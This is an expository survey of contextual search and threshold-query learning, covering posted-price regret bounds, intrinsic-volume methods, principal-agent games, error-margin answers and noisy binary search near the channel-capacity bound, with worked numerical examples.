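| Any method | d log(1/(ε√d)) | at least 40 | at least 200 |
| Probability distribution with a strip | d log(1/ε) | at most 147 | at most 1,477 |
| Projected Volume | d log(d/ε) | at most 1,760 | at most 26,600 |
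| Ellipsoids | d² log(d/ε) | at most 2,000 | at most 244,400 |

With ten weights, the guarantee for Projected Volume is only slightly better than the one for ellipsoids, which are much easier to compute. With a hundred weights, it is about nine times better.

These figures count an error of 0.02 and an error of 1 as one mistake each. Cosson and colleagues instead add up the sizes of the errors, and prove that a learner can keep the expected total below 12√d over any number of rounds, or about 38 for ten weights. No method can do better than order √d. If the learner starts with a known probability distribution for θ, their limit is 24 times the sum of its standard deviations along its principal axes. This sum stays large as long as θ is uncertain in even one direction, unlike a volume, which is a product of lengths. The logarithmic bounds are stronger for counting mistakes at fine precision,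 because a total error of 38 would allow about 3,800 mistakes of just over 0.01, more than twice the limit for Projected Volume.

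## When a refusal costs more than an acceptance

Counting mistakes or adding up errors treats a threshold that is too high the same as one that is too low. That may suit a doctor looking for the right dose, but not a seller. If a buyer would pay at most 0.63, a price of 0.62 loses the seller 0.01, while a price of 0.64 loses the whole 0.63 because the buyer walks away.

*Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (Paes Leme and Schneider, 2018) defines the pricing loss as u·θ − x if the price x is at most the buyer's limit, u·θ, and as u·θ if x is higher. The loss jumps when the price passes the limit, so a seller who knows the limit only approximately should charge the lowest value the limit could still have.

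A seller with T rounds could halve the interval of possible values until its width is 1/T and then charge the lower end. The remaining rounds lose at most 1 in total, but the halving loses more. A buyer whose limit is just above 0.5 accepts 0.5 and then refuses 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and each refusal loses the seller about 0.5. The halving takes log₂ T questions, so the regret grows in proportion to log T.

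### Raising the price in small steps

In 2003, Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton found a search method whose regret grows only as log log T, the logarithm of the logarithm of T. Their paper received the IEEE Computer Society's Test of Time 2003 Award for starting the study of how sellers learn from posted prices.

The seller first offers 0.5, which leaves an interval of width 1/2. In each phase after that, if the interval starts at a and has width Δ, the seller offers a + Δ², then a + 2Δ², and so on until the buyer refuses. Her limit then lies between the last two prices, so the new width is Δ². If she accepts every price up to a + Δ − Δ², the remaining width is also Δ². The widths are therefore 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, and a seller with 65,536 rounds needs four phases. After the last phase, the seller charges the lower end of the interval.

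Each phase loses at most 1.5, however narrow the interval is:

- The phase contains at most one refusal, which loses at most 1.
- It contains fewer than 1/Δ acceptances. The first loses less than Δ, and the possible loss falls by Δ² with each further acceptance, so together they lose less than 1/2.

After k phases, the width is 2^(−2^k), which reaches 1/T when k = log₂ log₂ T. The first offer loses at most 0.5 and the rounds after the search lose at most 1, so the total regret is at most 1.5·log₂ log₂ T + 1.5. For 65,536 rounds, this bound is 7.5, while bisection can lose almost 12. For 2^64 rounds (about 18 quintillion), the search takes two more phases and loses at most 10.5, while bisection can lose almost 58.

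The buyer with a limit of 0.63 shows where the difference comes from. Both methods end with the same interval of width 1/65,536.

| | Bisection | Kleinberg and Leighton |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the search | 16 | 79 |
| Refusals | 9 | 4 |
| Loss from refusals | 5.67 | 2.52 |
| Loss from acceptances during the search | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Loss in the remaining rounds | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Total regret | 6.49 | 3.44 |

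The second search needs five times as many questions as the first, but it has lower regret because most of them end in a sale at almost the full price.

The best exponent for the step size is 2. With steps of Δ³, the seller could get about 1/Δ² acceptances and lose a total of about 1/(2Δ) on them, or 128 when the width is 1/256. With steps of Δ^1.5, the seller would lose very little on acceptances but would need more phases and could face a refusal in each. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no method can improve on the order of log log T.

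### Area and perimeter

With several weights, the possible loss from an accepted price depends on the width of the candidate set K in the direction u. Paes Leme and Schneider start with two weights and the absolute error, which is the distance between x and u·θ. They look for a measure of K that falls in every round by an amount proportional to K's width in the direction u.

Area alone fails, as the thin rectangle showed. The perimeter is proportional to the average width of K over all directions, but a cut barely shortens it if K is thin in direction u and long in the perpendicular direction. The method therefore uses both area and perimeter. Let w be half the width of K in direction u, and let h be the length of the cut through the midpoint of the range.

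- If w is at least h, the learner cuts at the midpoint. The discarded part of the boundary runs out to a distance w and back, so it is at least 2w long. A new edge of length h replaces it, and the perimeter falls by at least 2w − h, which is at least w.
- If w is less than h, the learner halves the area. K contains two triangles with base h and height w, so its area is at least wh, which is more than w². Halving the area therefore lowers its square root by at least 0.29w.

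In both cases, the error is at most a constant times the fall. If K starts as a unit square, the total error is at most 8 + 2√2, or about 10.8, however many rounds there are.

Intrinsic volumes extend this idea to more weights. If a plane figure grows by a distance r on all sides, its new area is

area + perimeter · r + πr².

The figure's intrinsic volumes are the coefficients of this formula, divided by constants that depend only on the dimension. They are V₂, the area; V₁, half the perimeter; and V₀, which is always 1. For the rectangle of length 1 and height 0.01, V₂ is 0.01 and V₁ is 1.01. On a line, V₁ is the length of an interval. In three dimensions, V₃ is the volume, V₂ is half the surface area, and V₁ is proportional to the average width. A body in d dimensions has an intrinsic volume V_j for each j from 0 to d, proportional to the average size of its j-dimensional shadows.

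For absolute error with d weights, Paes Leme and Schneider's learner halves one of these measures in each round. It uses the volume when K is well rounded and lower-dimensional measures when K is thin. Its total error is O(d⁴), regardless of the number of rounds. Paes Leme and Schneider also show that the simpler rules of always halving the width or always halving the volume have finite total error, but their bounds for those rules grow exponentially with d.

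### Cautious prices with many weights

For the pricing loss, Paes Leme and Schneider combine intrinsic volumes with Kleinberg and Leighton's phases. The seller picks one of the intrinsic volumes and sets a low price, so that an acceptance reduces that volume only slightly, while a refusal lowers it to the next level.

With several weights, the levels must lie closer together than with one. Suppose K has size about ℓ in each of d directions, one per weight, and a refusal should reduce that size to ℓ^α. The price then cuts off a piece with roughly (ℓ^α/ℓ)^d of the volume. An acceptance removes that piece, so there can be about ℓ^(−d(α−1)) acceptances, each losing up to ℓ. Their total loss stays constant if d(α−1) = 1, so α = 1 + 1/d. The exponent α is therefore 2 for one weight, 1.5 for two and 1.1 for ten.

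The seller now has to get through about d times as many levels in each of the d measures, and the proof allows a loss of order d² at each level, so the regret is O(d⁴ log log(dT)). The best earlier bound, from the work on Projected Volume, was of order d log T. Ignoring constants, the new bound is lower for ten weights only when T has more than 4,000 digits.

Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*, removed most of the dependence on d. They inflate K by a distance z on all sides and measure the volume of the result, which combines all the intrinsic volumes in one number.

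For absolute error, the learner finds the power of two just above the width of K in direction u, divides it by 8d to get z, and sets the threshold that halves the inflated set. In the thin triangle from the previous section, tea weights run from 0 to 1. Halving the triangle's original area would put the threshold for tea at 0.29, because most of the area is near the base. Here z is 1/16, which gives the inflated triangle a nearly constant thickness, so the threshold that halves it is 0.49.

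Each answer removes at least a quarter of the inflated volume. That volume never falls below that of a ball of radius z, so the learner can use each z only O(d log(1/z)) times. The possible error halves from one scale to the next, so the total error over all scales is O(d log d).

The pricing version uses scales of width 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. At scale δ, the seller picks a price with roughly √δ of the inflated volume below it (a quarter when K is 1/16 wide), so a refusal leaves at most that share of the volume. The inflation distance is δ³/(16d). By the same argument about the ball, there are at most about 6d refusals per scale, plus an extra term that halves from each scale to the next. With log log T scales, the regret is O(d log log T + d log d). Once the width is at most 1/T, the seller charges the lowest possible value.

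| | Pricing loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | log log T | constant |
| Paes Leme and Schneider | d⁴ log log(dT) | d⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues | d log log T + d log d | d log d |
| Lower bound | d log log T | d |

The lower bounds again come from asking about one weight at a time. They assume that every weight can be large at once, and Liu and colleagues show that their own upper bounds also hold under that assumption. The √d bound of Cosson and colleagues is smaller because they limit the length of θ to 1. For pricing, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) treats the dependence on T as settled.

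The pricing loss also makes some prior knowledge less useful. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer cares about only one of d attributes, but not which one. For absolute error, Liu and colleagues give a method whose total error grows only like the square of log d. For pricing, they prove that the regret over d² rounds must be at least of order √d. In their construction, each product features one attribute strongly and all the others weakly. With 100 attributes, the buyer would pay 0.71 if she cares about the featured attribute, and 0.07 otherwise. A high price tests one attribute, and if she refuses, the seller loses a sale he could have made at 0.07. Finding the right attribute takes about 50 such tests on average, which costs about 3.5 in lost sales. With absolute error, a wrong guess doesn't lose a sale, so the learner can rule out many attributes at once.

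### A third action

The bound of d log log T depends on the buyer having only two options. *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal, such as a firm, that pays an agent to carry out one of several actions. The principal offers the agent a fixed share of the reward that her action produces. The agent picks the action with the highest pay minus cost, which may be to do nothing. In one version of the model, the principal knows the rewards, and each action's cost is a dot product u·θ, where the direction u is known and θ is hidden.

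When there is only one action besides doing nothing, this is the pricing problem. Feng and colleagues prove that with two such actions, the regret of any method must grow at least as fast as T^(1/4), even with only two hidden weights. For a trillion rounds, T^(1/4) is 1,000, while log₂ log₂ T is 5.3.

A known, attractive action can hide the comparison the principal needs. Suppose task B has a reward of 3.2 and an unknown cost. If B is the only task, a share of one half pays the agent 1.6. She does B if it costs her at most 1.6 and does nothing otherwise, so her choice is an ordinary yes-or-no answer about the cost.

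Suppose the agent can also choose task A, which has a reward of 4 and a known cost of 1. At a share of one half, A leaves her with 2 − 1 = 1, so she chooses B only if it costs at most 0.6. If she chooses A, the principal learns that B costs more than 0.6 but not whether it costs more than 1.6. A larger share doesn't help, because it raises her pay for A more than her pay for B. If B costs more than 0.8, she won't choose it at any share. Even if the principal doesn't need B today, learning its cost would be useful, because the same θ determines the costs of later actions.

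If the principal offers a share just below one quarter, task A pays the agent less than it costs her, so she must choose between B and doing nothing. If she does nothing, the principal loses the profit of 3 that a share of one quarter would have earned from A. The principal can instead stay with a safe share that always secures either the known action or the unknown one. The more of the candidate set the known action hides, the less this safe share loses per round. The adversary in the proof can't make the information and the safe share's profit both arbitrarily small, so it chooses how much to hide in each round to keep the total loss high.

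Feng and colleagues also give a method whose regret with two hidden weights grows like T^(4/5), well above the lower bound of T^(1/4). With more weights and a fourth action, their lower bound rises towards √T. The problem is this hard only when the available actions change and the principal must set a single share for all of them. Regret of order log log T is possible if the actions never change. It is also possible if the principal can set a separate payment for each action, because raising the payment for B then leaves the pay for A unchanged.

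### Buyers who change or differ

The low regret of cautious pricing also depends on the buyer's value staying fixed. A seller who charges just below that value loses the sale as soon as it falls slightly. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* lets the hidden vector move by a total of at most V over T rounds. Even if every product is the same, the regret is at least of order √(TV) + log log T.

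A simple calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the seller finds the value and then charges a margin m below it. The margin costs m per round, or Tm in total. A refusal now requires the value to have fallen by at least m, so there are at most V/m refusals, each losing at most 1. The sum Tm + V/m is smallest when m = √(V/T), where it equals 2√(TV). With T = 65,536 rounds and a total drift of V = 0.01, the margin is 0.0004 and the sum is 51, compared with at most 7.5 for a value that never moves. This sum leaves out the cost of searching again, which the seller must do after a refusal and also at regular intervals, because a buyer whose value has risen keeps accepting the old price. Including these costs, the paper's method for identical products has regret O((√(TV) + 1) log T). For varied products, the bound is O((d² + d^1.5·√(TV)) log² T).

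Differences between buyers raise the regret even if nothing changes over time, because the seller must repeat a price to estimate how many buyers would accept it. According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), Kleinberg and Leighton had already shown that regret must grow at least like √T if each buyer's value is drawn independently from an unknown distribution. For K* types of buyer and varied products, Lykouris and colleagues give a method with regret of about K*·√(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their lower bound is of order √(K*dT) for large T, so only the dependence on the number of types remains open.

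If each value also contains random noise from an unknown distribution that may have jumps, the best possible regret rate is T^(2/3). In *Optimal Contextual Pricing under Agnostic Non-Lipschitz Demand*, Xu and Wang (2026) achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for products that arrive at random. For 65,536 rounds, √T is 256 and T^(2/3) is about 1,600, while log₂ log₂ T is 4. These figures understate the gap between random buyers and a fixed value, because regret for random buyers is measured against a seller who knows only the distribution of values, while regret in the fixed-value problem is measured against one who knows the exact value.

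## Answers that can be wrong near indifference

A buyer who would pay up to 0.63 for an item is unlikely to refuse it at 0.2 by mistake, but she may well refuse it at 0.625. If mistakes happen only in such close cases, the learner can allow for them in advance and still search by cutting the candidate set. However, this limits how precisely it can learn her preferences, no matter how many questions it asks.

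### Errors within a fixed margin

In the error-margin model, the answer is correct whenever the agent's value u·θ is more than γ away from the threshold x. If the distance is γ or less, either answer is possible, and the learner has to prepare for the less helpful one. All directions have length 1, so γ represents the same distance in every question.

In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this rule for comparisons between pairs of options. They relate it to the just noticeable difference from psychophysics, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can reliably detect. This is a fixed percentage of the stimulus, so someone who needs a 2 percent difference to tell two weights apart needs 2 grams at 100 grams and 20 grams at a kilo. On a logarithmic scale, both are the same margin, ln 1.02, or about 0.02.

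Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose the buyer rounds her limit of 0.63 to the nearest tenth and compares prices with 0.6. She then wrongly refuses any price above 0.6 and up to 0.63, but makes no other mistakes. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a value by at most 0.05, so γ is 0.05. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) calls 0.63 the true value and 0.6 the perceived value. A doctor looking for the right dose needs the true value, whereas a seller's revenue depends on the perceived one.

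An agent that settles for a nearly optimal choice also fits the model. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study agents whose choices are within ε of the best available. Such an agent can miss the best choice only when the one it makes is almost as good.

The learner can handle random noise by choosing a margin γ large enough to cover it. Cohen and colleagues set γ to √2·σ·ln T, where σ measures the spread of the noise and T is the number of rounds. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the noise then stays within the margin in every round. For 65,536 rounds, the margin is about 16σ.

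### What a wrong answer does to an ordinary search

Ordinary binary search cannot recover from a wrong answer, because later cuts only shrink the interval. If the buyer who rounds to 0.6 wrongly refuses 0.625, the search converges to 0.6, an error of about 0.03. A wrong answer can occur only at a threshold within γ of the true value, so when the preference is a single number, the interval never ends up more than γ away from that value.

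With several weights, small errors can combine into a large one. Suppose a buyer values a kilo of coffee at 0.5 and a kilo of tea at 0.25. She wrongly accepts a kilo of tea at 0.27, then wrongly refuses a box with a kilo of tea and 100 grams of coffee at 0.28, although it is worth 0.3 to her. Each answer is off by only 0.02. Together, however, they imply that the tea is worth at least 0.27 and the box less than 0.28, so 100 grams of coffee must be worth less than 0.01 and a kilo less than 0.1. The learner's estimate for coffee is therefore at least 0.4 too low. The two questions had almost the same direction, differing only by 100 grams of coffee, so scaling up to a kilo multiplied the combined error of 0.04 by ten.

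### Moving the boundary back

The learner discards only vectors that could not have produced the answer. After a yes at threshold x, it keeps every vector with u·θ of at least x − γ. After a no, it keeps every vector with u·θ of at most x + γ. Because an answer can be wrong only when the true u·θ is within γ of x, the true θ always stays in K.

In the coffee example, a margin of 0.03 is enough. The learner then concludes that the tea is worth at least 0.24 and the box at most 0.31, so a kilo of coffee could be worth anything from 0 to 0.7. This range is wide, but it includes the true value of 0.5.

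With one weight, a question at the midpoint of an interval of width w leaves an interval of width w/2 + γ, whichever answer the agent gives. The table shows the search for the rounding buyer's limit with γ = 0.05.

| Price | Answer | Remaining interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | accepts | 0.45 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.725 | refuses | 0.45 to 0.775 | 0.325 |
| 0.6125 | wrongly refuses | 0.45 to 0.6625 | 0.2125 |
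| 0.556 | accepts | 0.506 to 0.6625 | 0.156 |
| 0.584 | accepts | 0.534 to 0.6625 | 0.128 |

The third answer is wrong, but 0.63 remains in the interval.

The learner has to measure the margin in the same units as the threshold. In one of the games that Haghtalab and colleagues study, a defender divides protection among several targets, and an attacker picks a target whose payoff is within ε of the best. If each extra unit of protection lowers the attacker's payoff by at least 1/C, an error of ε in payoff corresponds to at most Cε in protection. Their method therefore moves its boundary back by Cε.

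### A floor of twice the margin

The width w stops falling at 2γ, where w/2 + γ equals w. Each question halves the difference between the width and 2γ, so the width after n questions is 2γ + (1 − 2γ)/2^n. With γ = 0.05, the width is 0.107 after seven questions and 0.101 after ten.

For the rounding buyer, the interval closes in on 0.55 to 0.65. These are the values that round to 0.6, and buyers with any of these limits give the same answers to every question.

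The same limit applies to every method of questioning. Two agents with values 2γ apart can both say yes whenever the threshold is at or below the midpoint between their values, and both say no whenever it is above. Each of these answers is either correct or within the margin, so the learner can't tell the two agents apart. Any estimate is at least γ away from one of their values, so the learner can't guarantee a precision ε better than γ. The shifted search can get as close to γ as the learner likes. For γ = 0.05, it takes seven questions to guarantee an error of at most 0.055, compared with four if all answers are exact.

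Repeating a question doesn't help, because the model allows the agent to make the same mistake every time. (Random errors are different, since the learner can average them out.)

The floor is higher when the learner can't set a threshold and can only ask which of two options the agent prefers. Ajtai and colleagues consider three options, a, b and c, and an agent who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. These answers give no reason to choose one option over the others. If the learner picks a, the true values of a, b and c could be 0, γ and 2γ, which would make its choice 2γ worse than the best option.

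Errors can also accumulate. Suppose ten options are listed from worst to best, each γ better than the one before, and the learner sorts them by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The agent may answer that every neighbouring pair is already in the right order, which leaves the worst option in first place, 9γ below the best. Comparing every pair and ranking the options by their number of wins keeps the error to at most 2γ. For 1,000 options, that takes 499,500 comparisons. Ajtai and colleagues achieve the same guarantee with at most about 126,500.

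### The margin in higher dimensions

With several weights, the learner can at best narrow θ down to a ball of radius γ. If every answer is what an agent with the vector c would truthfully give, any θ within γ of c could have produced the same answers, because its value differs from that of c by at most γ in every direction. K therefore stays at least 2γ wide in every direction, unless the learner had excluded some of these vectors at the start.

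To shrink K, the learner can again set the threshold at the centroid and move the boundary back by γ. Let w be the width of K in the direction of the question. If γ is at most w/(d+1)², either answer still removes at least 1/e² of the volume, by Lobel and colleagues' lemma for cuts that miss the centroid. For the coffee question in the triangle, with γ = 0.05 and a price of 1/3, a refusal removes 38 percent of the area and an acceptance removes 49 percent. With exact answers, they would remove 44 and 56 percent.

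In ten dimensions, the condition allows a margin of only 1/121 of the width. If the learner estimates the centroid from random samples, the estimation error uses up part of that margin.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose there are ten non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, and γ is 0.05, six times what the lemma allows. If the learner asks about one weight at the centroid price of 1/11, a refusal still removes 22 percent of the volume and an acceptance removes 34 percent.

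A learner that chooses the questions can avoid the problem by asking about one weight at a time, so each weight behaves like the single number in the table. With ten weights between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.05, seventy questions narrow each weight to a range of 0.107, compared with 1/128 if the answers are exact. The value of an equal mix of all ten can still vary by √10 times 0.107, or 0.34. If the learner needs a more precise value, it can ask about the mix itself and narrow the range to close to 0.1.

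### When the candidate set becomes too thin

Once w falls below (d+1)²γ, the lemma no longer guarantees progress, but a question may still be useful. The learner can check before asking by computing how much volume each answer would remove. For the set of ten weights with γ = 0.1, an acceptance at the centroid price of 1/11 would remove nothing, because the boundary moves below zero. At a price of 0.11, either answer removes about 9.5 percent, because this threshold x makes the volume below x − γ about equal to the volume above x + γ. A learner who knows the direction in advance can look for such a threshold whenever w is more than 2γ. When w is 2γ or less, at least one answer removes nothing at any threshold.

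The rule is simpler for ellipsoids. Cohen and colleagues update their ellipsoid only if it is at least 4dγ wide in the direction of the question. At half that width, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining piece would be the old ellipsoid, so updating would not shrink it.

| | Smallest width with a guarantee | With ten weights | Volume removed at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted centroid cut | (d+1)²γ | 121γ | at least 13.5% |
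| Shifted ellipsoid cut | 4dγ | 40γ | 1.2% |
| Limit for any method | 2γ | 2γ | none guaranteed |

The ellipsoid method tolerates a larger margin but makes slower progress. Cohen and colleagues prove that it needs at most 20d²·ln(20(d+1)/ε) updates when the starting radius is 1 and the stopping width ε is at least 4dγ. This bound is ten times their bound for exact answers.

When K is thin in one direction, a survey designer can switch to a direction in which it is still wide, and stop when no wide direction is left. A seller can't switch, so in Cohen and colleagues' method the seller stops updating the ellipsoid and charges γ less than the lowest value it allows. The true value is then at least γ above the price, which is enough to secure the sale despite the noise. With ten weights, the seller gives up at most 41γ per sale.

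The seller can still learn something from these sales. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* describes a method that stores every answer as a shifted halfspace, even in rounds when the ellipsoid doesn't change. The method uses the halfspaces to set the price and the ellipsoid only to decide whether to ask another exploratory question.

The known guarantees therefore require a margin much smaller than the precision the learner wants. Even when C is 1, Haghtalab and colleagues need ε to be at most 1/(33n) of the target accuracy for n targets, or 1/330 for ten targets. For random noise, Krishnamurthy and colleagues require σ to be below about 1/1,650 of the desired precision with ten weights and 65,536 rounds. The corresponding figure for Cohen and colleagues is about 1/630, but unlike Krishnamurthy and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't allow for arbitrary answers.

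### If the learner does not know the margin

A shift that is too small can fail in the same way as no shift. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* gives an example in which the hidden vector moves by up to 3δ while the seller shifts its cuts by only δ. Two questions in nearly parallel directions leave a range from 0 to δ for the first weight, although its true value is 1/2. The seller then charges nothing for a product worth 1/2. The buyer accepts every time, so the seller can't detect the mistake from the sales.

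The paper solves this problem by keeping several candidate sets, with shifts of δ, 2δ, 4δ and so on, and using every answer to cut all of them. The set with a shift of 4δ still contains the true vector and is at least 1/2 wide in the direction of the first weight, so the learner keeps asking. The learner charges a cautious price only when every non-empty set is narrow enough for its shift.

The same method works for a learner who faces a fixed θ but doesn't know γ. A vector that moves by at most γ changes the agent's value by at most γ, so it produces the same kind of errors as a margin of γ. If a candidate set becomes empty, its shift was too small, but a shift can also be too small when its set still contains vectors, as the example shows.

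### Letting the agent answer "about equal"

The floor of 2γ exists because a yes near the threshold looks the same as a yes far above it. Suppose the agent says "about equal" whenever u·θ is within γ of the threshold x. A yes then means that u·θ is more than x + γ, whereas in the error-margin model it only means that u·θ is at least x − γ. "About equal" means that u·θ lies between x − γ and x + γ, so it cuts K on both sides.

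Suppose γ = 0.05 and the interval runs from 0 to 1. A yes or no at 0.5 leaves an interval 0.45 wide, compared with 0.55 for the other agent. An answer of "about equal" leaves a width of only 0.1, which the other agent's answers can approach but never reach. If the interval is 0.3 wide, a question at its midpoint leaves a width of 0.1 after any of the three answers.

The search can also narrow the interval below 2γ. Suppose the buyer with a limit of 0.63 says "about equal" at 0.625, which places her limit between 0.575 and 0.675. The learner next offers 0.575. She would say "about equal" if her limit were 0.625 or less, but she says yes, so her limit is between 0.625 and 0.675. At 0.6 she says "about equal", which leaves 0.625 to 0.65. The learner can reach any precision by repeatedly choosing a price at which she would say "about equal" if her limit were in the lower half of the interval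 and yes if it were in the upper half.

If γ is unknown but constant, the learner can find both ends of the range of prices that she calls about equal. The midpoint of this range is her limit, and half its length is γ.

This depends on the agent using the third answer consistently. If she can also guess yes or no within the margin, a yes again shows only that u·θ is at least x − γ. An agent who never used the third answer would match the original model, so the floor of 2γ would apply again. "About equal" would still save questions whenever she gave it, since one such answer narrows u·θ to a range of width 2γ.

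## Answers flipped at random or by an adversary

A buyer can also answer wrongly when the price is far from her limit, perhaps because she misread the offer or pressed the wrong button. Moving the boundary back by a fixed margin does not protect against such a mistake, and a learner who discards part of the candidate set K after every answer can permanently lose the true vector θ. If the mistakes are independent, the learner can average them out by asking more questions and reach any precision. But if an adversary chooses which answers to falsify, the learner can only keep the damage per false answer small.

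### Asking the same question again

Suppose a learner wants to find which of 1,000 small price intervals contains a buyer's limit. Each answer is wrong with probability p, however close the price is to the limit, and errors are independent even when a question is repeated. Ten questions are enough if every answer is right, but with p = 0.1 that happens only 35 percent of the time.

The simplest remedy is to ask each of the ten questions nine times, 90 questions in all, and take the majority answer. A majority of nine is wrong with probability 0.0009, so all ten majorities are right more than 99 percent of the time.

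Most of the repetitions are unnecessary, because the first few answers usually agree. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, Gu and Xu (2023) analyse a rule that stops early. The learner starts with even odds between yes and no, and each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1−p)/p, which is 9 here. The learner moves on when one answer leads by four, which puts the odds in its favour at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The right answer's lead grows by 0.8 per question on average, so it takes about five questions to reach four. The whole search takes about 50 questions and fails 0.15 percent of the time.

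### Updating probabilities instead of discarding positions

A learner that settles each question by repeating it before moving to the next can't use later answers to detect an earlier mistake, but a learner that never discards a position can. This second learner starts by giving all positions the same probability, then repeats three steps.

1. Ask at the median, the price with half of the total probability on each side.
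2. Multiply the probabilities on the side that the answer supports by 2(1−p), and those on the other side by 2p. With p = 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. The total stays at 1, because each factor applies to half of it.
3. Stop when one position holds almost all of the probability.

The buyer with a limit of 0.63 shows how this search recovers. Suppose she refuses the first price, 0.5, by mistake.

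| Price | Answer | Probability, after the answer, that her limit is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | wrongly refuses | 0.10 |
| 0.278 | accepts | 0.18 |
| 0.401 | accepts | 0.32 |
| 0.470 | accepts | 0.58 |

The next price is 0.571, so the search has returned to the correct side of 0.5 without repeating a question. In ordinary binary search, the three acceptances would only have moved the learner closer to 0.5. Here they are also evidence against the refusal, since a buyer with a limit well below 0.5 would probably have refused at least one of these prices.

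### The capacity bound

A correct answer multiplies the probability of the true position by 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2. Measured in doublings, the average gain per answer is 0.9·log₂ 1.8 + 0.1·log₂ 0.2, or 0.531. For any error rate p, the gain is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures in bits the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. It is 0 when all answers are right, and 1 when p is 1/2 and the answers are no better than coin tosses. Raising a probability from 1/1,000 to almost 1 takes about ten doublings, so the learner needs about 19 answers (log₂(1,000)/0.531).

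No method can do much better, by a counting argument. Among n answers, about pn are wrong, and there are roughly 2^(nH(p)) ways to place the errors, so each position can produce about that many sequences of answers. The learner can tell N positions apart only if their sequences don't overlap, and there are only 2^n sequences in total. So N·2^(nH(p)) can be at most 2^n, and n must be at least log₂ N/(1 − H(p)). The quantity 1 − H(p) is the capacity of a channel that flips each transmitted bit with probability p.

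The method comes from communication. According to *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), Horstein studied the problem in 1963 for channels with feedback, and the search algorithm that Burnashev and Zigangirov published in 1974 is a special case of his coding scheme. A sender who can see what the receiver has received so far uses each bit to say whether the message lies above or below the receiver's current median. The buyer does the same when she answers a question at the median price. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) credits Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal (1994) with the general model of independent errors, which also covers tasks such as sorting.

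After 19 answers, the search may still have been unlucky. To keep the probability of failure below δ, Burnashev and Zigangirov's method needs at most

(log₂ N + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1−p)/p)) / (1 − H(p))

questions on average. In 2023, Gu and Xu found the exact cost, apart from terms that become negligible as N grows:

(1−δ)·log₂ N/(1 − H(p)) + 2·log₂(1/δ)/((1−2p)·log₂((1−p)/p)).

The second term is the number of questions needed to confirm the result. It has a factor of 2 because the learner must check both that the limit lies above the bottom of the chosen interval and that it lies below the top. The factor 1−δ appears because a learner allowed to fail with probability δ can save questions by sometimes giving up before asking any.

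The table compares the methods for p = 0.1 and a failure rate of at most 1 percent.

| | 1,000 positions | 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed majorities (of 9 and 11) | 90 | 220 |
| Repeating until one answer leads by four | 50 | 100 |
| Updating probabilities, 1974 guarantee | 37 | 56 |
| Gu and Xu, main terms only | 24 | 42 |
| Capacity bound, with no term for confidence | 19 | 38 |

With 1,000 positions, most of the improvement over fixed majorities comes from stopping early. Updating has a clearer advantage with more positions, because it needs fewer than two questions per halving, while repetition needs about five.

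These figures are averages, except those for the fixed majorities. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, proved that a method limited to a fixed number of questions can also come close to the capacity bound for large N, and that a reliable method uses nearly that many questions in almost every run. But the learner must be able to choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Zhu and colleagues show that if it has to fix all the prices in advance, as in a printed questionnaire, the number of questions grows in proportion to N instead of log N. Even with perfect answers, separating 1,000 positions then takes 999 prices.

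### When errors become more likely near the threshold

A constant error rate is rarely realistic. A buyer with a limit of 0.63 may accept 0.2 almost every time and 0.62 only slightly more than half the time. Karp and Kleinberg introduced a model for this in 2007, in which the probability of a yes can take any value at each price, as long as it never rises when the price rises. The learner looks for a price at which this probability is within ε of a target, such as one half. Gretta and Price give a medical example, the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Near that dose, a single death or survival gives almost no information about whether the dose is too high.

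Repeating a question helps here, unlike in the error-margin model, but the learner may need many more questions. If ε is 0.1, the buyer might accept every price below the target 60 percent of the time and every price above it 40 percent of the time. Each answer is then wrong with probability 0.4 and carries at most 0.029 bits. Searching 1,000 prices takes about 343 questions, compared with 19 at an error rate of 0.1, not counting the extra questions needed to reach a chosen confidence level. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of questions.

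Updating at the median can also stall. If many prices have acceptance rates very close to one half, the median keeps moving among them, and no single position accumulates most of the probability. Any of these prices is an acceptable result, however, and Gretta and Price prove that if the search runs slightly longer than the capacity bound, a fixed share of the prices it visits are acceptable. The learner therefore sorts the visited prices, keeps a few evenly spaced ones as candidates, and runs a cruder search among them.

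Karp and Kleinberg had already found two methods with the right growth rate but very large constant factors. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two beats plain repetition only when the number of positions has about 100 billion digits. In their experiments with ε = 0.1 and at least 1,000 positions, the new method needed fewer questions than repetition, and repetition needed fewer than either of the older methods. With a billion positions, repetition needed 2.3 times as many questions as the new method.

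The same search can find the median of a random quantity. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses it for a learner who can ask only whether a new random reward is at most x. A seller who faces a new customer each time could find the population's median limit the same way.

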